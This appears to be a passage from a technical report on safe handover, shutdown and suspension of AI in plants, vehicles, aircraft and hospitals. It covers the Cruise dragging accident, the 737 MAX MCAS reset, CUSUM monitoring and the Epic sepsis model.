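Critch and Krueger (2020) gave an early general statement of this problem in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which examines how technical research might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They observed that shutting down an AI could simply mean that it stops exerting control, but that this could be extremely unsafe if it is steering a car or an aircraft. They therefore treated shutdown as a special case of handover, and suggested defining a safe shutdown as reaching a state from which a human controller can proceed safely. They found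 little technical work on methods that would apply to many kinds of system and proposed research to develop some.

Critch and Krueger also warned that a method designed for one system might not work for another. A car hands over to one driver, but an automated air traffic control system would hand over to several controllers, who would have to coordinate. Later work has produced general terms and patterns more than ready-made methods. The 2024 ISO/IEC specification defines the steps of a transfer, and the Simplex architecture, which is older than the proposal, describes how a backup takes over. Engineers using either still have to work out the safe states of each process.

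### Processes that can stop and processes that cannot

The chemical reactor in the example can stop. After a trip, the reaction dies down as it uses up the chemicals left in the vessel.

A nuclear reactor can stop its chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. This decay heat is roughly 6 or 7% of full power just after shutdown, about 1.5% an hour later and about 0.5% after a day. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce about 15 megawatts the next day. A reactor's safe state is therefore "shut down and cooled", which requires water and usually electricity. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

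An aircraft in flight has to reach a runway before it can stop, and over an ocean that may take hours. A patient who cannot breathe without a ventilator may suffer brain damage after about five minutes without oxygen, so if the machine fails, a nurse or doctor has to squeeze air into the lungs with a hand-held bag.

In a power grid, generation has to match demand from second to second, and stopping means a blackout. Critch and Krueger describe a hypothetical AI that manages a city's grid and lets a single person decide to shut it down. When the AI obeys, many people may suffer or die. Restarting a grid is slow because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with the few that don't and reconnect the rest piece by piece. When power failed across Spain and Portugal shortly after midday on 28 April 2025, operators did not finish restoring the transmission grid until the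 early hours of the next morning.

### Five responses, from mildest to most drastic

A designer can let the AI continue with less authority, hold its last safe command, pass control to a backup, move to a minimal-risk condition or stop the process. Any response that is safe only for a limited time must stay safe until the next one can take effect.

Continuing with reduced authority suits a problem that affects only part of the AI's work. If the reactor's AI is allowed to lower the set-point but not raise it, the plant can run for a whole shift and lose only some yield and some of the operator's time. This response is unsuitable when nobody can tell what is wrong with the AI, because the fault may also affect the work the AI is still allowed to do.

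Holding the last safe command only buys time. The most recent command may be the faulty one, so the system has to store the last command that passed its checks. How long the process then stays safe depends on how fast conditions change:

hold time = (limit − present value) / fastest credible rate of change.

A reactor at 180 °C that could heat up by 1 °C a minute has 20 minutes before the trip at 200 °C, which is enough for a four-minute handover and four minutes of extra cooling. At 5 °C a minute it has four minutes, which is too short for both. An airliner flying at 450 knots with 60 nautical miles of clear path ahead can hold its course for eight minutes. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres a second and may reach a bend in two seconds.

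Passing control to a verified backup can be safe indefinitely, though performance will be poorer. The designer still has to state a time limit if the backup depends on something that runs out, such as a battery.

In the car industry, a minimal-risk condition is a stable stop that a vehicle makes when it cannot or should not finish its trip. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates the requirement, because SAE J3016, the standard list of driving-automation terms, requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. A car can stay parked at the kerb for hours but may be hit within minutes if it stops in a motorway lane. Stopping also abandons the trip and may block the road.

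A technical analysis that the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator describes how its cars responded to faults, depending on how well they could still drive. A car with a harmless fault finished its shift, and one with a tolerable fault completed its trip under stricter limits and returned to the depot. A more serious fault made the car pull over. If the main driving system partly failed, the car slowed gradually and steered away from places such as junctions. If it failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. A car with the most serious kind of fault could therefore stop in a dangerous place, because it needed working sensors and steering to reach a safer one.

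Stopping the process removes the hazards of running it, but the stopped process may still need cooling, power or supervision. Stopping also causes the greatest loss of production.

The next table applies these responses to four hypothetical AI systems. The durations are rough illustrations that a designer would have to replace with measured ones.

| AI system | Response when the AI loses control | How long it stays safe | Cost | Next step if it fails |
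|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: chooses an airliner's route in cruise | A conventional autopilot holds course and altitude | Minutes, until traffic, terrain or weather requires a change | A less efficient route | The pilots fly to the nearest suitable airport |
| Medicine: adjusts a ventilator | The ventilator returns to settings that a doctor chose | Minutes to hours, depending on the patient | Less well-matched support and closer monitoring | Staff ventilate the patient by hand |
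| Energy: reroutes power in a grid | The grid keeps its present connections while operators take over | Until demand or generation changes substantially | Less efficient use of the lines | Operators cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout |
| Road transport: drives a taxi | The car pulls over | Hours at the kerb | A stranded passenger | The car stops in its lane, where it may be safe only for minutes |

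### What an unnecessary shutdown costs

Even where stopping is safe, stopping the process whenever the AI looks doubtful can wear out the equipment. The reactor monitor with the middle threshold produced about 80 false trips a year. The reactor would keep running if each trip only disconnected the AI, but if each one stopped the reactor, the vessel would cool down and heat up again about 80 times a year. If the manufacturer allows for 400 such cycles before the metal may crack, the vessel would reach that limit in about five years.

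Every stop leads to a restart, which takes the plant through conditions its operators rarely see. The explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 happened while operators were restarting a unit after maintenance.

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a nuclear station that cuts turbine maintenance on an AI's advice. Even an unnecessary turbine trip places a real demand on the reactor's protection system, because the turbine was using the reactor's steam. If the protection system fails once in every 10,000 demands, the reactor will fail to shut down about once in 10,000 years with one turbine trip a year, or once in 2,000 years with five.

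The regulators use this AI as an example of a system whose failure appears to have little or no direct effect on safety. They warn that existing engineering practices may not reveal such a secondary effect, and say that avoiding undue stress on reactor protection systems is a key safety principle.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

A move to a safe state can also injure someone directly. At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A woman crossing against the pedestrian signal passed in front of the robotaxi, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 miles an hour without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's lane, and then fled.

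The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. It had slowed by only half a mile an hour, to 18.6, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact, but less than a tenth of a second later it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

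After a collision, Cruise's software could keep the car where it was or pull it over out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of the car had hit it and how severe the collision seemed. Exponent, the engineering consultancy that wrote the analysis in the Cruise filing, traced the second movement to an error about the point of impact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact.

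The car was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over was supposed to end, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Better recognition of pedestrians would not by itself have prevented the pull-over, because the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person when it chose its response, and it still chose to pull over.

The other safeguards acted too late. The car requested remote help and staff in Arizona connected within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. A monitor for mechanical faults finally brought the car to a stop after her body made a wheel slip and the software registered a loss of driving ability. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

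Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. It found no hardware failure or software fault that contributed to the accident, so the system acted as programmed on the information it had. Koopman cautions that Cruise commissioned the published reports and that readers should assume they show the company in the best possible light.

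Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that the car would stay still in the same situation. By then California had suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of failing to disclose the dragging. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* (2024) reports that the federal road-safety regulator fined Cruise $1.5 million for not fully reporting the accident. Cruise also accepted responsibility in an agreement with federal prosecutors.

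### A hazard analysis for the protective move

A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, how much harm it could do and what would prevent it. Moving to a safe state needs its own hazard analysis because it is a separate task that often begins when information about the surroundings is least reliable. After a collision, for example, a car's sensors may be damaged, and a person may be too close for them to detect.

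Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argues that pulling over does not minimise risk in every situation. He suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because people had complained about its cars blocking traffic, although the published report does not confirm this. He thinks a car should not move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be underneath, and that a short wait for remote staff is worth the disruption.

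A rough calculation supports him. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under or against the car, *D* the harm from dragging them and *B* the harm from blocking the lane until a person has checked. Moving at once is justified only if

*p* × *D* < *B*.

If dragging someone is 100,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for two minutes, the car should move only if *p*, the chance that moving will drag someone, is below 1 in 100,000. Software that has just lost track of a pedestrian cannot establish that the chance is so low. Moving can be the better choice when *B*, the harm from staying put, is large, for instance when the car has stopped on a railway crossing or is on fire, so "never move" would also be a poor rule.

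Designers may leave a case out of the analysis because it seems too unlikely. Cruise employees described this one as an "insane hypothetical". In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year covers 50 million miles, so it could average between one such collision every two years and five a year.

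The reactor plant needs the same analysis, because even cooling the vessel can be dangerous if the feed continues. If the vessel cools to 160 °C, for example, the reaction slows and unreacted chemicals build up. They may then react all at once when the vessel warms again. A fallback that lowers the temperature that far also has to cut the feed, and the designer needs a way to confirm that the feed valve has closed.

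### How MCAS reactivated after pilots countered it

Once a process is in a safe state, a person or a system must decide when the automation may restart. On the Boeing 737 MAX, that decision was built into the software of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which is conventional automation, not AI. The aircraft's engines are larger than its predecessor's and sit higher and farther forward, which made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some extreme manoeuvres, such as approaching a stall. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down.

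MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one. If that sensor was stuck at a high reading, pilots could counter MCAS with a switch on the control wheel, but releasing the switch reset the system, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later (FAA, 2020).

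Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position. If each command moved it by the maximum of 2.5 degrees, and the pilots reversed only 1 degree each time before releasing the switch, the stabiliser would be 4.5 degrees out of place after three rounds. Repeated commands could move it so far that the pilots could no longer hold the nose up with the control column.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On that aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same problem, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The FAA took this as evidence that an average crew could cope, and responded to the accident by requiring a revised emergency procedure. But one successful recovery was weak evidence that other crews would manage. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed,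 killing all 157 people on board, and the FAA grounded the model three days later. It eventually required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and to stay inactive if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can now act only once when the angle exceeds a threshold, and cannot act again until the angle has fallen well below it. Releasing the trim switch no longer resets it. Boeing's *737 Updates* says that MCAS never moves the stabiliser further than a pilot can counteract with the control column alone. Boeing also added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops erroneous stabiliser commands from either.

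Under the old reset rule, the system reset when the pilot stopped correcting it, whether or not the problem had ended. A person who overrides an automatic system has probably noticed something wrong, so the system should stay off until someone deliberately turns it back on. In the reactor plant, an AI that regained control ten minutes after every override could repeatedly set the temperature to 185 °C, and the operator would have to lower it to 178 °C each time.

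Separate thresholds for removing and restoring the AI prevent switching caused by a noisy signal, but they do not protect against a failed sensor. If the impurity sensor fails and shows 0%, the AI will regain control while the material is still contaminated. Automatic return is reasonable when nobody has overridden the AI and an independent measurement confirms that the problem has passed. Nesti and colleagues' backup could return control to the neural network because the monitor measured directly that the rod was steady again. Designers should still limit the number of automatic returns. For example, the plant could allow one per shift and, after a second trigger, keep the AI off until someone has found the cause.

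### Who may authorise a restart and what they need to know

The more serious the event, the less the decision to restart should depend on people who benefit from an early restart. The FAA kept the 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full-time, and it appointed a board of experts who had played no part in the original approval. American airlines had to install the new software, test both sensors and put their pilots through special training before flying each aircraft again. Each country made its own decision. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) summarises a separate European design review and sets the conditions for flying in the European Union.

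A chemical plant needs a simpler version for everyday events. The operator on shift could restore the AI after a handover with a known cause, such as an impurity that the laboratory has confirmed is gone. If the cause is unclear, the operator's supervisor and the engineer responsible for the AI should both have to agree, because the supervisor may be under pressure to meet a production target. After a plant shutdown, operators should restart the reactor without the AI and restore the AI only when the process is steady. A restarting reactor may be outside the AI's operating domain, since the plant's records contain far more hours of normal running than of start-ups. Restarting the reactor and the AI separately also makes it easier to find the cause if something goes wrong.

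Before restoring the AI, the people in charge need to know why it lost control and whether that cause is gone. They also need a measurement of the process that doesn't come from the equipment that failed. If the AI uses the past few hours of readings, someone has to check that these include the time it was disconnected. Otherwise its first proposal may suit the reactor's condition before the disconnection rather than its current one.

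The AI can then run in shadow mode for a few hours while the operator compares its set-points with their own. When the AI regains control, the plant could limit its first set-point change to 1 °C, so that one bad output cannot undo the recovery. If nobody has found the cause, the operator should keep control and the plant should accept the lower yield.

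## Suspending a deployed AI when its performance declines

Triggers and restart rules deal with immediate problems, but an AI's performance can also decline over months while each of its outputs looks sound. If its error rate rises from 5% to 8%, a doctor who sees ten of its outputs a day will get about one extra error every three days and will probably not notice the change. The decline is visible only in a record of many cases, and the remedy is to suspend the AI.

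### Changed inputs and changed meanings

Suppose an AI forecasts a region's electricity demand from the weather. In a summer hotter than any in its training records, its inputs have changed, although a given temperature may still produce the same demand as before. Engineers call this data drift. If thousands of households then install heat pumps, a cold day raises demand more than it used to. The temperatures look ordinary, but the relation between temperature and demand has changed, which is called concept drift.

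Engineers can detect data drift immediately by comparing recent inputs with the training data, although the drift may be harmless. To detect concept drift reliably, they must compare the AI's answers with the correct ones.

The choice of measure matters too, because a model can get worse on one measure but not another. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. The researchers trained it on records from 2016 and 2017 and ran it, without updates, on records from 2018 to 2023. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen admitted patient higher than a randomly chosen patient who went home. It averaged 0.875 in the later years, slightly better than the 0.860 in training. But the average daily error in the number of beds needed rose from 0.04 to 7.42.

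The model still ranked patients well, but its probabilities no longer added up to the actual number of admissions. Some increase in this error was likely because the researchers had fitted the model to the earlier data, but most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital could have kept using the model to decide whom to see first, but should have recalibrated it or stopped using it to plan beds.

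### The cumulative sum chart

A control chart plots a running measure of performance and raises an alarm when the measure crosses a limit. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence of decline case by case. To use it, a hospital first chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and an unacceptable one, such as 8%. Each case then gets a score, the logarithm of how much more probable its result would be at 8% than at 5%:

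- an error adds ln(0.08 / 0.05) = 0.470
- a correct answer adds ln(0.92 / 0.95) = −0.032

The hospital adds each score to the sum, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and suspends the AI when the sum reaches 4. At that point, the results since the last reset are about 55 times as probable at an 8% error rate as at 5%, because e⁴ ≈ 55. About 15 correct answers cancel out one error, and nine errors in a row are enough to suspend the AI. Without the reset, the sum would fall far below zero during a good year, and a later decline would take longer to detect.

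If the error rate really is 8%, the sum gains on average

0.08 × 0.470 − 0.92 × 0.032 ≈ 0.008

per case. It therefore needs roughly 4 / 0.008 = 500 cases to reach the limit. The reset shortens the average to about 390, but the number varies a great deal from one decline to the next, so 500 is a sensible figure for planning. At a 5% error rate the sum tends to fall and stays near zero most of the time, though a run of bad luck will occasionally carry it to the limit. Standard approximations give these averages for three possible limits:

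| Limit | Cases until suspension at 8% error | Cases between false suspensions at 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270 | 2,800 |
| 4 | 390 | 8,400 |
| 5 | 510 | 24,000 |

Raising the limit from 4 to 5 makes false suspensions almost three times rarer but keeps a failing AI in service for about 120 more cases. The chart detects a large decline much faster: at a 20% error rate, the sum reaches 4 in about 60 cases. It detects small declines poorly because the sum rises on average only when the error rate exceeds about 6.4%. An AI whose error rate rose from 5% to 6% could stay in service for thousands of cases.

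The acceptable error rate should depend on what would replace the AI. If staff make errors in 10% of cases without the AI, suspending an AI that makes errors in 8% will harm patients. In that case, when the alarm goes off, staff should look for the cause while the AI keeps working, perhaps with a second person checking its output.

### When the truth arrives late

The chart can only count cases whose true answer has arrived. Suppose an AI judges from scans whether a growth is cancerous, and the biopsy result arrives 30 working days later. If the AI needs *N* results to reach the limit, a share *s* of patients have a biopsy, the hospital sees *v* patients a day and results take *d* days, the number of patients who pass before the alarm is

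*N* / *s* + *v* × *d*.

If the AI sees 25 patients a day and all of them have a biopsy, the total is 500 + 25 × 30 = 1,250 patients. At an 8% error rate, the AI is wrong about 100 of them, roughly 37 more than at 5%. If only one patient in five has a biopsy, the total rises to 2,500 + 750 = 3,250.

Those biopsies are also a biased sample. Doctors order them mostly when a scan looks suspicious, so a cancer that the AI misses may not enter the record until it causes symptoms. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces the study of this problem, known as verification bias, to research on diagnostic tests from the 1980s.

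Hospitals can watch for early signs that an AI's performance is declining. *TRIAGE*, a proposal for assessing clinical AI, suggests tracking the AI's inputs, predicted risks and confidence, and periodically testing it on new patients whose diagnosis is known. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* adds frequent overrides by staff and excessive alerts as warning signs. A laboratory can expect such signs after it changes a batch of reagent or an analyser. They are grounds for investigating the AI but weak grounds for suspending it, since staff may override it more often because they are tired of its alerts.

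A random audit produces better evidence but takes up people's time. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* discusses an AI that would report normal X-rays in the UK with no radiologist involved. Ordinary quality checks compare radiologists' reports with one another, so they could not be used for these X-rays. The paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. If they read one in twenty, the AI must call 10,000 X-rays normal before 500 have been audited. Waiting for staff to report errors is unlikely to reveal much, according to the paper, because staff report few problems with medical devices.

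### Averages that hide a failing group

An overall error rate can hide poor performance in one group, just as average calibration can. If one clinic has a tenth of a hospital network's patients, and the AI makes errors in 14% of cases there and 4% elsewhere, the average is still 5% and the overall chart shows no decline. A separate chart for that clinic would reach the limit after about 100 of its patients.

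Separate charts produce more false alarms when each patient appears on several of them. If the hospital splits its patients only by clinic, each patient counts once and false suspensions are about as frequent as before. If it adds charts by age, sex and type of scanner, each patient counts four times and there are about four times as many false alarms. Feng and colleagues also note that a hospital may need more data before launch to set a threshold for each group. They add that the strictest test, which looks for overconfident predictions in any group, can raise an alarm over a very small group or over a flaw the model had from the start.

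Twenty hospitals, each with 25 patients a day, produce 500 cases daily, so a supplier that pools their data could detect a faulty software update within days of the results arriving. Pooling would hide a fault at a single hospital, so the supplier should chart the pooled data and each hospital should chart its own.

### When a correct warning looks wrong

All these calculations assume that the AI's answer does not affect the outcome it predicts, but a warning does, because people act on it. Suppose an AI monitors 1,000 patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and warns about 100 of them. Without treatment, 60 of the 100 would develop sepsis. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases.

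| | If nobody acts | If doctors act |
|---|---|---|
| Warned patients who develop sepsis | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other patients who develop sepsis | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 60% | 30% |
| Share of sepsis cases that had a warning | 75% | 60% |

The AI is equally good in both columns, but a hospital that charts its apparent errors could suspend it because 30 of the patients it warned about were treated in time and never developed sepsis. An AI that warns of an overheating reactor has the same problem if the operator cools the vessel in time.

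In a 2026 preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon measured this effect in simulations. When the AI raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed share of correct warnings was about 65% below its true value and the observed share of cases caught was about 40% below its true value, although the AI itself had not changed.

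They propose adding back the harm that the warnings prevented:

true share of correct warnings = observed share + (cases prevented per patient) / (share of patients warned).

In the example, that is 0.30 + 0.03 / 0.10 = 0.60. The 0.03 is the difficult part because someone has to estimate how well the treatment works on these patients, and the estimate is wrong if doctors choose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records. No test can rule that out. The method also covers only AI systems that make one prediction per patient, not those that update a patient's risk throughout a hospital stay.

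One measure, the share of patients without a warning who stay well, needs no correction. It is 880 out of 900 in both columns. Ansari and colleagues show that this share stays accurate as long as the AI influences treatment only through its warnings. A hospital can use it to detect missed cases, but not false warnings.

Withholding warnings from a few randomly chosen patients would measure the AI's performance directly, but Ansari and colleagues object that this could put those patients at risk once the warnings are part of normal care. Another approach is to study only patients who received standard care, and *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) presents a cumulative sum procedure for such data. The procedure works best when treatment decisions do not obscure the AI's failures. Ansari and colleagues say the paper's simulation results suggest that it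 becomes less effective as clinicians trust the AI more.

Stable accuracy can also be misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that predicts which patients with advanced cancer will live longest and reserves radiotherapy for them. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they no longer receive it, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner, as predicted, and the model's measured accuracy improves. The paper's proofs cover a simplified case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one.

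A hospital needs to track patients' outcomes as well as the AI's accuracy. Outcomes are an imprecise measure of the AI's effect because they also change with the seasons, staffing and other treatments. But if accuracy falls while fewer patients develop sepsis, the hospital has reason to investigate before it suspends the AI.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known AI warning system in American hospitals is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

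*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%, while raising alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients. About one alert in eight was correct. The AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

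The model may never have worked well in Michigan, so this was not necessarily a decline. A chart that used the model's first months there as the acceptable standard would have shown no problem. Results varied between hospitals, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests of the first version with AUROC values from 0.47 to 0.83.

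Samuel Finlayson and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021 that the University of Michigan had switched off its sepsis-alert model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and caused spurious alerts. Staff noticed the flood of alerts themselves, but a rise in missed cases would have been much harder to see.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. They ran the first version silently alongside it so they could compare the two on the same patients. To compare alerts, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

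| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Wong and colleagues also warn that their figures may be too favourable. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. Acting on a warning can therefore make an AI look better than it is, as well as worse. The rate of sepsis did not change significantly after the switch, which makes a large bias less likely.

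Hospitals kept using the first version after its poor results were published. All four health systems, including Michigan's, used it for alerts until they switched to the second. According to Epic, in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### How common decline is, and who checks for it

Decline is common but not inevitable. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found decline in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields, but cautions that this figure does not predict how many pathology tools will decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose mediocre AUROC of around 0.70 stayed stable for 19 weeks. The same review reports that only 58.1%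 of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and that most of those had no continuous check for drift.

Recall records show only part of what goes wrong in service. In 2025, researchers including Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University matched 950 AI devices authorised in the United States with the regulator's recall data. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Many recalls correct a device without withdrawing it. The records contain only problems that somebody noticed, so they probably undercount slow declines.

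### What regulators ask for

A supplier that finds a decline will usually want to retrain the AI, but changing an approved medical device can require a new application. To avoid this, the manufacturer can submit its planned changes along with the device, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise both together, as described in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Data Privacy + Security Insider's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) lists three parts of such a plan: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

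The maker of a mammogram AI might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan's protocol could require 2,000 test images from that scanner and forbid release if the AI missed more cancers than before. Its impact assessment would cover the risk that retraining makes the AI worse on older scanners. Such a plan speeds up the repair, but it does not tell a hospital when to stop using the AI. Most manufacturers of AI devices have no such plan, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

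The FDA has so far mostly made recommendations about monitoring. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes a draft guidance in which the agency warns that performance may degrade in use and says manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The FDA has since asked for comments on how to measure performance in use, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says new frameworks for evaluating it are still to come. The law firm also notes that the agency is relaxing oversight of tools whose output clinicians can review independently, which leaves more of the monitoring to hospitals.

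The FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. This would be safe only if monitoring led to quick suspension, and the biopsy example shows how many patients can go through before a device is suspended. The discussion paper also raises the problem of a manufacturer whose device relies on another company's general-purpose model, which may itself need monitoring. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no requirements. Comments are open until 19 October. Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026) reports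 that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, under a written plan. If the provider finds that the system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the AI to suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the AI presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act does not set an error rate or number of cases that triggers suspension, so each organisation needs its own stopping rule. These duties will become binding only when the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

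### Who suspends the AI, and who does its work

The organisation that uses the AI should be able to suspend it, because the organisation can see the local results and is responsible for the patients or the plant. The supplier needs a separate power to suspend a faulty version everywhere. Within a hospital, one named person should be able to order a suspension at any hour, with a deputy for absences. That person should not be responsible for the savings the AI was supposed to produce. Any clinician should be free to stop relying on the AI for a patient they are treating, but one clinician's bad experience is not enough evidence to withdraw it from everyone.

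The hospital should also agree in advance that the AI stops when the chart reaches its limit, without a meeting to decide whether the alarm is real. At 25 patients a day and 250 working days a year, a limit of 4 would cause one false suspension about every 16 months. That rate is acceptable if work can continue safely. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop, so that staff can start looking for the cause before they have to suspend the AI. It also recommends a plan for returning to an earlier version of the software, and treats retraining as an option only after the cause is known. If a new scanner is producing poor images, retraining the AI on them may hide a fault that engineers should repair.

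Bureau Veritas' *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), written for ships and offshore installations, include manual procedures for restoring operation after an AI fails, which need staff to carry them out. A breast-screening clinic that suspended an AI like the one in the MASAI trial and returned to double reading would immediately need about 80% more readings. If it had already cut its radiologists' hours to match the lower workload, it would have to delay screening, borrow staff or keep using an AI it no longer trusted. Before it reduces staff, a clinic should therefore work out how long it could manage without the AI, and its remaining staff need regular practice working without it.

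During the suspension, the AI can keep running in shadow mode, where its warnings don't influence treatment. The hospital can then measure its accuracy without distortion from treatment given in response to its warnings, and use the results to help decide whether to reinstate it. The hospital could require, for instance, 500 shadow cases with an error rate near 5% and separate results for the group in which the decline began. If the decline affected only one clinic or one type of scanner, the hospital can suspend the AI there and keep using it elsewhere.

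## Testing the operator and the AI together

Before a plant or hospital relies on operators to catch an AI's mistakes, someone has to test whether they do. The operator and the AI have to work on the same cases, including some that the AI gets wrong, because neither the AI's own error record nor the operator's qualifications can show whether the operator catches its mistakes.

### Why separate tests are not enough

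An AI's errors and its operator's errors are not independent, because the operator sees the AI's advice. If the AI gives wrong advice in 5% of cases and the operator working alone makes errors in 10%, the pair's error rate may not be as low as 0.5%, the product of the two figures.

Suppose the advice cuts the operator's error rate to 5% when it is right and raises it to 40% when it is wrong. If *w* is the share of wrong advice, the pair's error rate is

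0.05 × (1 − *w*) + 0.40 × *w* = 0.05 + 0.35 × *w*.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Operator alone | AI alone | Operator with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 6.75% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 14.3% (one in seven) | 10% | 14.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 12% |

When the AI gives wrong advice in 5% of cases, the pair makes errors in 6.75%, more than 13 times the 0.5% that multiplying their error rates would give. The pair does better than either member alone only when the AI is wrong in between one case in thirteen and one case in seven. Below that range the AI does better alone, and above it the operator does. In the experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined, one of the two typically did better alone than the pair did.

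### What the average hides

Over 1,000 cases with 5% wrong advice, the errors fall as follows:

| | Operator alone | Operator with AI |
|---|---|---|
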